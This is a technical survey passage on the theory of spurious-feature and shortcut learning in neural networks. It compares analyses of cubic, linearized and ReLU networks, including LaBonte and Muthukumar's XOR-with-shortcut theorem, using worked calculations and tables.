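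The gap exists because the upper bound on spurious growth leaves out the minority examples, which counteract that growth. In the exact update, the two constants are initially proportional to β_c³ for the core feature and ρβ_s³ for the spurious one, so the core feature has the larger constant throughout the gap. Its relative advantage should not shrink later, because as the network learns some of the spurious feature, minority examples gain loss weight relative to majority examples, which further weakens the net spurious growth. With equal starting projections and negligible noise, the network should therefore learn the core feature first in this range too, even though it is smaller. Deng and colleagues do not prove this, and their experiments do not test it.

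### Training runs with a 2% minority

Deng and colleagues trained a network of 40 neurons on 10,000 artificial examples with a minority share of 2%. Each example had three patches in random order, with 50 numbers in each patch. In the first dataset, the core feature had size 0.2 and the spurious feature had size 1.

Standard training gave 0% accuracy on the worst group and 97.7% on average over 10,000 new examples. A classifier that used only the spurious feature should score 0% and 98%. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, sped up learning but gave the same accuracies.

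Cubing turns a fivefold difference in size into a 125-fold difference, and multiplying by ρ = 0.96 makes the spurious feature's growth constant 120 times the core feature's. If the projections onto both features started equal, the core feature would need about 120 times as many steps to start growing rapidly, even if the loss weights never shrank.

In the second dataset, Deng and colleagues reversed the sizes and kept the minority share at 2%. The network now learned the core feature, and the spurious projection stayed small, as the theory predicts.

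The runs support the theory's account of widely separated sizes, but they provide little evidence about the thresholds, since a ratio of five is far from 1.4%. The long-term outcome is also uncertain, because Deng and colleagues trained every network "until convergence" without giving a numerical criterion. With a 2% minority, the spurious feature alone can reduce the loss from 0.69 to about 0.10. The loss curve could look flat at that point while the core projection was still growing very slowly.

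### When standard training learns both features

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that standard training learns both the spurious and the core feature. Their model differs from Deng and colleagues' in three relevant ways.

Both features have size 1 and share one patch, while a second patch contains noise. The feature that plays the core role, which Chen and colleagues call invariant, disagrees with the label in a fraction α of examples, whereas a core feature as defined earlier never disagrees. The theorem uses a linear activation, σ(z) = z. They acknowledge that this makes the network equivalent to a linear model with its weights arranged differently.

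The training data come from two environments, or sources, with the same α but different disagreement rates for the spurious feature, β₁ and β₂. (β_c and β_s are sizes, not rates.) The theorem requires α, β₁ and β₂ to be below 1/2, so that each feature carries some information about the label. It also requires enough examples, small starting weights, little noise and a suitable learning rate. Under these conditions, both projections grow and converge. If α is also larger than the average of β₁ and β₂, the spurious projection grows by more than the invariant one at every step.

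In the simulation, α is 0.25, so the invariant feature matches the label in 75% of examples. The spurious rates are 0.1 and 0.2, so the spurious feature matches the label in 85% of examples on average. The initial steps are proportional to 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the invariant feature and 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.7 for the spurious one. Because the activation is linear, these steps do not depend on the current projections, so the invariant feature initially moves about 71% as far as the spurious one.

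With the same two constants but cubic growth, if both features started at 0.01, the slower one would have reached only 0.035 when the faster one took off. So the activation alone can determine whether the weaker feature grows alongside the stronger one or stays near its starting value.

The two theorems also cover different periods. Deng and colleagues cover only training up to T₀, when the network has just learned the spurious feature. Their lower bound on core growth is positive throughout this period, so a core projection that starts above zero keeps growing, although too slowly to matter by T₀. Chen and colleagues follow training until both projections settle, and they note that the spurious feature can also dominate in their model if training has too few steps. The results are therefore compatible, even though a network can have learned almost none of the core feature at T₀ in the first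 model and both features by the end of training in the second.

A network that learns both features can still predict poorly for the minority. If we solve the equations of Chen and colleagues for the point where growth stops, with unlimited data, the invariant feature contributes log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 to the output and the spurious feature contributes log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. When the invariant feature is right and the spurious one is wrong, the margin is 1.10 − 1.73 = −0.63, so the network makes a mistake. The network follows the spurious feature whenever the two disagree, which is the best strategy on the training data because the spurious feature is more reliable there.

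Chen and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that their theorem explains why last-layer retraining works so well. In their linear network, every neuron receives the same update except for its sign, which depends on the neuron's output weight. All neurons therefore learn the same mixture of the two features, with only small differences left over from random initialization. Retraining the output weights can rescale that mixture but cannot easily separate the two features.

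Their experiment with a nonlinear network is better evidence that standard training learns usable core features. They used images of handwritten digits whose color predicted the training label better than their shape did. On test images with the color correlation reversed, a standard output layer on the learned features was 12.4% accurate. They then kept those features fixed and trained the output layer with a method that penalizes classifiers whose output scale suits one training environment better than another. This raised accuracy to 59.8%, compared with about 72% for a network trained without the misleading correlation. The original network had therefore learned a good deal about shape, although its output relied mainly on color.

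For nonlinear activations, Chen and colleagues offer only an argument about early training. It relies on an earlier theorem that a wide two-layer network trained with squared loss initially behaves much like a linear model. That theorem requires an activation that is either piecewise linear, such as the ReLU, or smooth with bounded first and second derivatives. The cubic activation meets neither condition, so the argument does not apply to Deng and colleagues' network.

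## What nearly linear accounts of early training explain

Early in training, a wide network with the ReLU or most other common activations behaves almost like a linear model, so linear algebra is enough to work out which feature it learns first. The cubic activation is different because growth compounds from the first step.

### Why a wide network starts out nearly linear

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved that the predictions of a two-layer network trained with the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², stay close to those of a linear model for about d log d / η steps, where d is the input dimension and η is the learning rate. The proof requires that d is large, that no direction dominates the inputs, and that both the network's width and the number of examples are somewhat larger than d. If the data vary by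 similar amounts in every direction, the linear model has time to converge within those steps.

The explanation comes from the neural tangent kernel. For the hidden weights it is, up to scaling,

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) × average over neurons of σ′(w_j·x) σ′(w_j·x′)

With the ReLU, the average is the fraction of neurons that are on for both inputs. Two random high-dimensional inputs are almost perpendicular, so a neuron that is on for one has about a 50% chance of being on for the other. The fraction is close to 1/4 for nearly every pair, so K(x, x′) is close to ¼ x·x′, which is the kernel of a linear model.

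In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a network with 50 inputs and 256 hidden neurons had the same loss as its linear approximation for the first 1,000 steps. After that, the linear model stopped improving while the network continued to improve. Networks with four hidden layers, trained to tell photographs of cats from those of horses, also followed the linear model for about 1,000 steps. The theorem allows networks to depart from the linear model later in training, so it does not require lazy training.

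### Directions with large eigenvalues come first

Let f(x) = β·x be a linear model, and let M be the matrix whose (i, j) entry is the average of xᵢxⱼ over the inputs. Under the squared loss, the error along each eigenvector of M shrinks independently, in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where λ is the eigenvalue, η is the learning rate and t is the training time. Directions in which the inputs vary most have the largest eigenvalues, so the model learns them first.

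Suppose the background is twice as large as the bird, so that x = y v_c + 2b v_s, with no noise and a minority share of 5%. In the plane of the core and spurious directions,

M = [ 1, 1.8 ; 1.8, 4 ]

The eigenvalues are 4.84, for the direction (0.42, 0.91), and 0.157, for the direction (0.91, −0.42). The first direction is mostly spurious, and its error halves every 0.14 units of ηt. The second is mostly core, and its error takes 4.4 units to halve. Starting from β = 0, each feature contributes the following amounts to the output:

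| ηt | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Label × output, majority | Label × output, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Moving along the fast direction increases the contributions of both the spurious and core features, which fits the majority examples. Moving along the slow direction increases one contribution and decreases the other. Only the minority examples indicate which one should increase, and there are few of them, so the model gets them wrong until ηt is about 3.

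The linear model eventually stops using the background entirely, because the bird determines the label exactly and is observed without noise. This no longer holds when the core feature, the bird, is noisy.

### How noise affects what the linear model keeps

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, apply the linear approximation to noisy features. Each class has its own core direction, and each background has its own spurious direction. An input is v_c + v_s plus Gaussian noise, where the lengths ‖v_c‖ and ‖v_s‖ are the sizes of the features. The noise-to-signal ratio of a feature is the standard deviation of the noise along its direction divided by its size:

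R_c = σ_c / ‖v_c‖,  R_s = σ_s / ‖v_s‖

Yang and colleagues treat a feature with a smaller ratio as simpler to learn. They use the squared loss and prove one theorem for each of two early phases of training.

Theorem 4.1 covers the first phase, which lasts for a number of steps on the order of √(d^(1−α)/η), where α is a small constant. With two equally common classes and two backgrounds, the contributions after t steps are approximately

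core: ηζ²t ‖v_c‖² / d

spurious: ηζ²t ρ‖v_s‖² / d

Here ζ is the average slope of the activation at the start, which is 1/2 for the ReLU. Early in training, noise has no effect, and the spurious feature leads if ρ‖v_s‖² > ‖v_c‖². With a minority share of 5%, this means ‖v_s‖ must be at least 5.4% larger than ‖v_c‖.

Theorem 4.3 describes the network after about d log d / η steps, when the linear model has converged. It assumes balanced classes and a minority that becomes a vanishing share of the training set as the set grows. The core contribution is then at most

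√2 R_s / R_c

plus terms that vanish as the dimension and the number of examples grow. If R_s is far below both R_c and 1, the spurious feature supplies nearly all of the output.

The proof compares the losses of two models. A model that uses only the spurious feature fits every majority example up to noise, and its average loss is at most R_s². A model with core contribution p picks up noise along the core direction, so its loss is at least R_c²p²/2. The best model can't have a higher loss than the spurious-only one, so R_c²p²/2 ≤ R_s², which gives the bound.

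The assumption of a vanishing minority matters a great deal. The contributions below come from solving the least-squares equations for this data model, not from the paper. In every row, R_s/R_c is 0.1 and the theorem's leading term is 0.14.

| R_c | R_s | Minority share | Core contribution | Spurious contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
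| 0.1 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the core feature dominates even though it is ten times as noisy as the spurious one. With a 5% minority, the core feature contributes more than even a noise-free spurious feature unless R_c is above about 0.32. The minority must therefore be very small compared with the noise for R_s/R_c to predict which feature the converged model uses.

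When the minority group is almost absent, the spurious feature is the better predictor on the training distribution because it is less noisy. A statistically optimal classifier would also rely on it, so we can explain Theorem 4.3 without assuming that gradient descent is biased toward simple features. Yang and colleagues describe the network as ignoring the core feature even though it is more predictive, but the core feature is more predictive only if we disregard the noise.

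Both theorems also need an assumption beyond the result of Hu and colleagues, who show that the network and the linear model agree on average over whole examples. Yang and colleagues evaluate the network on a core or spurious feature alone, which is not a typical input, and assume that the two still agree. They checked this on colored digits by giving a two-layer network only the color or only the digit, and the linear model remained close to the network. A corollary states that majority and minority examples receive different outputs early in training. It does not need the extra assumption, and Yang and colleagues use the corollary to find minority examples.

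Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe the same competition in terms of clusters of examples. They define a feature as an eigenfunction of the kernel, which is a function of the input that the kernel only rescales when averaging it over the data. For a linear network, they prove that each eigenfunction is a projection onto one direction. Its eigenvalue is the average noise variance plus an amount that grows with the size of the clusters along that direction.

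If the bird and the background have equal size 1, the majority lies along v_c + v_s and the minority along v_c − v_s. With noise variance s and a 5% minority, the eigenvalues are s + 1.9 and s + 0.1, so the network fits the majority direction faster. Lim and colleagues also prove a formula for the weights of the linear network that minimizes the squared loss. In this example, the label times the average output is

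majority: 1.9 / (s + 1.9)

minority: 0.1 / (s + 0.1)

At s = 0.01 these are 0.99 and 0.91, and both groups have almost perfect accuracy. At s = 1 they are 0.66 and 0.09, which gives 92% accuracy on the majority and 58% on the minority. So the imbalance between the groups persists after training only if the examples within each cluster are scattered.

Lim and colleagues use this result to challenge the idea that networks keep using shortcuts mainly because the logistic loss rewards ever larger margins. They add a penalty on large outputs to the logistic loss and prove that, as the penalty grows, the linear network's decision boundary approaches that of the squared-loss solution. The squared loss does not reward ever larger margins, yet its solution still favors the majority direction.

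### Availability, predictivity and regularization

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They vary availability by multiplying the feature by a constant, or by passing it through random nonlinear layers that the network must undo. Their core feature is only the more predictive of the two features and usually matches the label 90% of the time. They measure shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier.

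In their experiments, networks relied on a sufficiently amplified shortcut more than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. This bias was stronger in networks with ReLU or tanh activations than in linear ones, and stronger in deeper networks than in shallow ones. In image experiments, a ResNet-18 relied too heavily on a less predictive shape when that shape covered more pixels. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its color improved accuracy for birds on mismatched backgrounds.

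Hermann and colleagues prove that the kernel of a linear network has no availability bias. This can be reconciled with the example with the larger background because the two concern different stages of training. The larger feature grows faster early in training, but a converged linear model can cancel any amplification by using a smaller weight. Amplifying a feature together with its noise also leaves its noise-to-signal ratio unchanged. In these terms, availability governs the first of Yang and colleagues' phases and predictivity governs the second.

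Hermann and colleagues prove that the kernel of a ReLU network favors the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes very tight clusters. It measures how the learned function responds to rescaling each feature, and the two responses first differ in the ninth derivative. The result gives the direction of the bias but hardly explains its large size in experiments. Lim and colleagues object that clusters in real data are not tight, and that assuming they are removes the effect of group size.

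*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies how regularization affects a linear model trained to convergence. Each input has a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue water around it. To measure reliance on the spurious part, the paper replaces the core part with one from an unrelated example and calculates the covariance between the model's new output and the original label. If the model uses only the core part, this covariance is zero.

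The label in their model is a linear function of the core part plus random error. With more examples than input dimensions and no regularization, the expected covariance is zero, much as the background's contribution vanishes in the noise-free example above. Yang and colleagues put the noise on the features instead of the label, which makes the background useful for prediction even after the model has converged.

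Ridge regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, makes the model rely on the spurious feature again. It shrinks the weights most along directions with small eigenvalues, which are the directions that separate the core feature from the spurious one. In the example with the larger background, adding 0.5‖β‖² to the average of (f(x) − y)² leaves a core contribution of 0.36 and a spurious contribution of 0.51. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

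Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty also increases reliance on the spurious part. In photographs of boats and trucks, the spurious part is the background, which helps the model on test images that follow the training pattern. Bombari and Mondelli measure the simplicity of the spurious part by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. Spreading the background's variation more evenly across directions reduced the model's reliance on it.

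The result extends to a very wide network with random, fixed hidden weights. Such a network makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model with a ridge penalty, even if training includes no such penalty. The size of this implicit penalty depends on the activation. In one simulation, it was about 0.05 for tanh, and the network relied on the spurious feature. For an activation closer to linear, it was about 0.005, and the network hardly relied on that feature. This helps explain why a wide network can keep a spurious feature that unregularized linear regression would drop.

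### Where the linear approximation agrees with nonlinear analyses

Comparing the linear approximation with the nonlinear models shows how much of the learning order it captures:

| Setting | Linear approximation | Nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|
| Larger spurious direction, Deng and colleagues | Learns the spurious feature first while the core feature also grows | Learns the spurious feature while the core feature stays near its start |
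| Spurious bit and XOR core, LaBonte and Muthukumar | Learns only the spurious bit | Spurious feature dominates when the correlation is maximally strong |
| Parities of degree 4 and 10, Qiu and colleagues | Learns neither | Learns degree 4 first |
| Staircases, Qiu and colleagues | Learns the first bit of each | Learns both, from low degree to high |

The linear model matches the network best when the spurious feature is linear and the core feature is not. In that case, it learns the spurious feature at any nonzero correlation, but it can never learn the core feature, so it cannot predict whether the network will learn it later. For parities, the linear model cannot predict which feature the network learns first, because no single bit is correlated with the label. In the first row, where the cubic activation falls outside Hu and colleagues' theorem, the linear model and the network agree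 on which feature leads but not on how far ahead it gets.

Lim and colleagues tested the kernel account on nonlinear networks. In a two-layer ReLU network, the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to image backgrounds and to small patches added as shortcuts. The team also recalculated the kernel of a pretrained ResNet-18 during training and compared how closely its top eigenvectors aligned with the true labels and with a set of "shortcut labels". The shortcut labels aligned better on Waterbirds, but only by 0.015 ± 0.045 over five runs with the logistic loss and by 0.018 ± 0.008 with the squared loss.

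This test is partly circular, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at what the network predicted. The measure also failed in one of their experiments, where they shrank the birds and trained a ResNet-18 without pretraining. The background aligned less well with the kernel than the true labels did, yet the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background. The network had first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, the more common class, and this masked the background's influence.

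### What a fixed kernel cannot show

A fixed kernel cannot describe neurons specializing in one feature, because it treats the hidden weights as almost stationary. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) shows why this matters for networks that judge whether two symbols are the same. When these networks learn features, their hidden weights for the two symbols become parallel or antiparallel. Lazy networks, whose hidden weights barely change, cannot develop this structure and need much more training data.

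Nearly linear accounts also explain only some of the interactions between features. In a linear model, the core and spurious features compete because both reduce the same error. In a ReLU network, learning one feature also changes which neurons are active on each example, which changes the gradient for the other feature. Learning a staircase function depends on this effect. A fixed kernel can't capture it because it keeps every neuron's slope at its starting value.

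## How a linear shortcut takes over a ReLU network learning XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a ReLU network's training without holding its kernel fixed or training its layers separately. They prove that, given a single-bit shortcut and an XOR core feature, the network learns to predict from the shortcut alone, and they work out how long this takes.

### XOR with one extra bit

Each input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two bits differ and −1 when they match. The third bit, x₃, is the spurious feature, which equals the label with probability 1 − ε. The other d − 3 bits are noise, independent of everything else.

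A network with four hidden neurons can compute the label exactly:

f(x) = ½ [σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂)]

Here σ is the ReLU. Two inputs show how this network differs from a classifier that copies x₃:

| First three bits | Label | Group | Four-neuron network | x₃ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1 | +1 | majority | ½(2 + 0 − 0 − 0) = +1 | +1, right |
| +1, +1, +1 | −1 | minority | ½(0 + 0 − 2 − 0) = −1 | +1, wrong |

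The minority group consists of the strings in which x₃ = −y, so copying x₃ gives the wrong answer on every one of them.

### How a network learns XOR without a shortcut

The proof builds on *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023), which studies the same label and the same kind of network when x₃ is just another noise bit. Glasgow trains both layers together, using ordinary SGD on the logistic loss with a fresh batch at every step.

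According to the theorem, the average loss on new data tends to zero as d grows, after at most a constant times log(d)/η steps. Each batch needs somewhat more than d examples, and with a suitable learning rate, training uses d times a power of log d examples in total. A neural tangent kernel method needs on the order of d² examples, and any algorithm that treats all directions of the input space alike needs at least about d.

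Finding the core feature takes most of the training time. A random starting neuron points almost entirely along the noise bits, with only about 1/√d of its length along the direction needed for the core feature. The gradient in that direction is correspondingly small, but the component grows exponentially, so it catches up after a time proportional to log d. Glasgow calls this the signal-finding phase. By the end of this phase, at least a tenth of the neurons point strongly towards each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂.

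These neurons then come to dominate the output in a much shorter phase, which relies on training both layers. A neuron with large input weights gets larger updates to its output weight, and this makes the updates to its input weights larger too. If the output weights were fixed, neurons that had not found the feature might grow as fast as those that had, and Glasgow's proof would no longer work.

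### Four parts of a neuron

To add the shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's input weights into four perpendicular parts. Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the neuron's weights on the first three bits, and a is its output weight.

- The signal part, w_sig, lies along the diagonal that helps the neuron classify XOR correctly. A neuron with positive a raises the output, so it should be on when the first two bits differ, and its signal diagonal is (1, −1). A neuron with negative a should be on when they match, and its signal diagonal is (1, 1).
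- The opposing part, w_opp, lies along the other diagonal and pushes the output the wrong way.
- The spurious part is w₃.
- The orthogonal part, w_⊥, contains the weights on all the noise bits.

Suppose a is positive and the first three weights are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. The pair (0.3, −0.1) is the sum of a signal part, (0.2, −0.2), and an opposing part, (0.1, 0.1). If a were negative, the two would swap roles. In a network that has learned only XOR, every neuron has only a signal part.

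Each neuron's input weights start in a random direction with length θ, and its output weight starts at +θ or −θ. (In this section, θ means only this starting size.) The signal, opposing and spurious parts each start at about θ/√d, so the shortcut has no advantage in its starting weight. At d = 10,000, each of these parts is about 1% of the neuron's length, while the orthogonal part has length close to θ.

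### Where the head start comes from

While the network's weights are small, every margin is near zero, so all examples have nearly the same loss weight. The neurons then hardly affect one another, and the gradient formula gives how each part of a neuron changes. The rates below use the doubled logistic loss of LaBonte and Muthukumar.

The push on w₃ is a times the average of y x₃, counting only the inputs for which the neuron is on. A random neuron is on for about half of each group, so the push is

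a × ½[(1 − ε) − ε] = aρ/2

The exact formula has a small correction, because a neuron's weight on x₃ makes the neuron slightly more likely to be active in one group than in the other. During the early phase, this correction is at most (log d)^c/√d for some constant c.

For the signal part, compare each input with its partner, in which both core bits are flipped. The label, the spurious bit and the noise stay the same. If the neuron is on for both inputs, their contributions along the signal diagonal are equal and opposite, and they cancel. If it is off for both, neither contributes. Only pairs in which the flip switches the neuron on or off produce a push, and for these the core bits must contribute more to w·x than all the other bits together. LaBonte and Muthukumar obtain

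push on the signal part = (√2/4) |a| × P(|w₃ + noise| ≤ √2 ‖w_sig‖)

where "noise" is the contribution of the noise bits to w·x. It behaves roughly like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation θ. At the start, √2‖w_sig‖ is about 1.4θ/√d, so the probability is about 1.1/√d. Using Glasgow's approximation of this probability for small w₃, the push comes to

0.40 |a| ‖w_sig‖ / θ

With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the initial push is 0.45θ on the spurious weight and about 0.004θ on the signal part. The ratio is about 110, close to √d = 100. Half of all inputs turn the neuron on and so contribute to the spurious push, but only about one in ninety of the inputs that could contribute to the signal push does so.

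The parity calculation for a neuron with equal weights gives the same answer, although Qiu and colleagues assume even degrees, which excludes a single-bit shortcut. The constant term in the neuron's slope averages to zero for parities of higher degree, but for a single bit it contributes a push of ρ/2, regardless of the number of noise bits. An XOR bit gets a push of ½ξ₁, or about 0.40/√d.

### Phase Ia: the signs align

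The signs of a and w₃ are independent at the start, so they disagree in about half of the neurons. A neuron with positive a and negative w₃ is on mostly when x₃ is −1, and it then moves the output towards +1, the opposite of the shortcut. During training, the push on w₃, aρ/2, always has the sign of a, so a misaligned w₃ quickly shrinks to zero, changes sign and then grows in magnitude.

The largest misaligned weights are about θ√(log d)/√d, and each step moves them by about ηρθ/2. All neurons are therefore aligned after a number of steps on the order of

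√(log d) / (√d η)

LaBonte and Muthukumar call this Phase Ia. They show the phases in a training run with d = 100, ε = 0.1, η = 0.05 and ten neurons. In that run, a typical misaligned neuron has |w₃| = 0.1θ, and w₃ moves by 0.02θ per step, so it should cross zero after about five steps. In their plot of weight magnitudes, some of the curves for the spurious weights fall to zero and then rise again.

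The output weights never change sign during this phase. They start at size θ, while w₃ starts at only about θ/√d, so when the two conflict, w₃ changes sign.

### Phase Ib: exponential growth

Once the signs agree, the spurious weight and the output weight reinforce each other. SGD with small steps keeps |a| close to the length of the neuron's input weights, which is roughly |w₃| + θ while the orthogonal part stays near θ. This gives the two growth rules at the center of the argument:

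|w₃| increases per step by about η(ρ/2)(|w₃| + θ)

‖w_sig‖ increases per step by at most a constant × η(‖w_sig‖ + θ log^C(d)/√d)

Here C is a large constant. Each rule has a part proportional to the current size, which produces exponential growth, and a constant part, which starts that growth. The proportional parts are similar in strength, but the constant part is smaller for the signal by a factor of about √d, ignoring powers of log d, which gives the shortcut a head start.

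The constant part of the signal rule is an allowance for error, not an actual push. It covers the difference between a sum of noise bits and a Gaussian variable, the randomness of the batches, and loss weights that are only nearly equal. The allowance is loose, since at d = 10,000, log²(d) is about 85, which would cancel most of the factor of 100. The bound therefore guarantees a large head start only for very large d, although calculating the first push directly shows one at d = 10,000.

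The first rule is also slightly less exact than LaBonte and Muthukumar state. The spurious and orthogonal parts are perpendicular, so their combined length is √(w₃² + θ²), which can be smaller than |w₃| + θ by a factor of up to √2. This changes the constants in the phase's duration but not its order.

If we use the exact length, the spurious weight grows like θ sinh(ρηt/2) after t steps. The figures below, which are not from the paper, apply this formula to an aligned neuron with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05. The signal column is an upper estimate that assumes the signal keeps growing at its initial rate of 0.40.

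| ηt | Spurious weight, in units of θ | Signal part, in units of θ, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.074 |

The spurious and core parts of the weights start at the same size. By ηt = 1, the spurious part is about 30 times as large as the core part, almost entirely because of the constant push. After that, the ratio changes slowly because both parts grow exponentially at nearly the same rate.

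Phase Ib lasts on the order of log log(d)/η steps and ends when |w₃| is about θ log^C(d). By then, the signal and opposing parts have grown by at most a power of log d, so they are still vanishingly small compared with θ. The orthogonal part has hardly changed, because the noise bits are unrelated to the label and their effects on the weights almost cancel. Proving this takes some of the hardest mathematics in the paper, since small drifts in thousands of noise weights could add up.

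LaBonte and Muthukumar then prove that the network's prediction is x₃. For almost every string, the noise bits contribute no more than about √(log d) times ‖w_⊥‖ to w·x. Once |w₃| is well above this, x₃ alone determines whether a neuron is on. The neurons that are on all have output weights with the same sign as x₃, so the output has that sign too.

Without the shortcut, the network needs on the order of log(d)/η steps to find the core feature, so it learns the shortcut sooner, by a gap that grows with d. Learning the shortcut also shortens the period in which equal loss weights are a good approximation. For the rest of training, called Phase II, the proof has to account for how the margins change the loss weights.

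### The spurious rate is proportional to ρ

All three main analyses give a spurious push proportional to ρ and a core push that does not depend on it:

| Model | Early push on the spurious feature | Early push on the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Parities, Qiu and colleagues | (ρ/2)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1}) | ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}) |
| Cubic activation, Deng and colleagues | (3/2) ρ β_s³ q_s² | (3/2) β_c³ q_c² |
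| XOR, LaBonte and Muthukumar | (ρ/2) \|a\| | 0.40 \|a\| ‖w_sig‖ / θ |

In all three models, the factor ρ comes from the minority counteracting the majority. The advantage it multiplies is different in each model. For parities it is a larger Fourier coefficient, for the cubic activation a larger feature, and for XOR a push that does not shrink as d grows.

In the XOR model, the spurious weight grows exponentially at a rate of ρ/2, compared with about 0.40 for the signal. The two rates are equal at ρ = 0.80, or a minority share of about 10%. If the minority is larger than that, the signal initially has the higher exponential rate, and the spurious feature leads only because of its head start.

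The same formulas give a rough estimate of how correlation and dimension trade off. The spurious weight reaches size θ at ηt ≈ 1.76/ρ. Without a shortcut, the signal part would reach that size at ηt ≈ 1.25 log d, since it has to grow by a factor of √d at a rate of 0.40.

| Minority share, ε | Time for the spurious weight to reach θ | Dimension, d | Time for the signal to reach θ without a shortcut |
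|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 10,000 | 11.5 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 1,000,000 | 17.3 |

In this table, the spurious time does not depend on d, and the signal time does not depend on ε. With a 40% minority, the network should learn the core feature first when there are 100 bits and the spurious feature first when there are 10,000. For any fixed correlation, it learns the spurious feature first once d is large enough.

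### What Theorem 3.2 states

LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem holds for a sufficiently large constant C under five conditions. The notation a ≪ b means that a/b tends to zero as d grows.

| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | log(d) d^(−C) ≪ η ≪ 1/log³(d) |
| Width (number of neurons), p | log⁵(d) ≪ p ≪ d^C |
| Starting size | d^(−C/2) ≪ θ ≪ 1/log^(5C)(d) |
| Batch size, m | m ≫ d log⁶(d) / θ² |
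| Minority share | ε ≪ 1/log(d) |

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the network after T steps has

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

As d grows, majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Each accuracy is an average over all strings in the group, equally weighted. The number of steps T depends on the starting size:

- If θ is 1 divided by a power of log d, T is on the order of log(d) / (η log log d), and batches of d times a power of log d are enough.
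- If θ is 1 divided by a power of d, T is on the order of log(d)/η, but the batch size has to be a higher power of d.

LaBonte and Muthukumar present this as showing that the shortcut dominates even with enough data to learn XOR on its own. For the larger starting size, the comparison is weaker because training is too short, even though there are enough examples. Without a shortcut, the signal needs about 1.25 log(d)/η steps to emerge, and T is shorter than that by a factor that grows like log log d. For very large d, a network trained without the shortcut would not have learned XOR by step T either.

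The small starting size makes a better comparison. If θ = 1/d, the spurious weight needs about 2 log(d)/η steps to grow from θ to 1, and T is at least that long. A network without the shortcut should have learned the core feature by then, so the shortcut explains why the core feature is still missing at step T. This estimate combines the growth rates from the two papers, and neither proves it. The theorem also covers training only up to step T.

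### Which assumptions matter

Most of the conditions are there to make the proof work. The upper limit on the learning rate keeps each output weight in balance with its input weights, and the lower limit keeps the number of steps manageable. The width condition makes it almost certain that the random initialization is typical and includes output weights of both signs. Large batches keep each batch's gradient close to its average. The initial weights have to be small so that the loss weights are nearly equal in Phase I, and LaBonte and Muthukumar make them as small as the proof requires.

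Their simulation suggests that these conditions are much stricter than necessary. It shows the predicted phases with d = 100, θ = 0.01, ten neurons and batches of 5,000. Ignoring constants, the conditions at d = 100 would require more than 2,000 neurons and about ten billion examples per batch.

The conclusion does depend on the condition on the minority share, ε ≪ 1/log(d), which keeps the spurious weight growing through Phase II until step T. No fixed share satisfies this condition as d grows, because 1/log(d) tends to zero. It falls slowly, from 0.22 at d = 100 to 0.11 at d = 10,000 and 0.07 at d = 1,000,000, so a 5% minority could look small enough in an experiment but still violate the condition in the limit.

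The Phase I proof holds for any fixed minority share below one half. It shows that a sufficiently high-dimensional network reaches a point where it predicts from x₃ alone and misclassifies nearly the whole minority group. With a 40% minority, the network still reaches this point, but later. For a fixed share, the theorem does not rule out that the network learns XOR afterward.

The result also depends on the gap in degree between the two features. The shortcut is a single bit that correlates with the label by itself, and this correlation is visible on half of a neuron's inputs. If the shortcut were also a product of two bits, its early push would shrink with d as the core feature's does, and the factor of √d would disappear.

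The theorem assumes the inputs are strings of bits, because LaBonte and Muthukumar use the symmetries of such strings to write the average gradients in closed form. Gaussian inputs would need a different argument. The result still holds if the data is rotated, since neither the random initialization nor SGD favors any direction.

The theorem requires fresh examples in every batch, so it does not apply to training that repeatedly uses a fixed dataset. It also does not cover batches of a single example or networks with more than two layers. The data contain one core and one spurious feature, whereas a photograph may contain several shortcuts of different difficulty, and the theorem does not cover how learning one shortcut would affect learning the others.

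## Why learning the spurious feature slows the core feature

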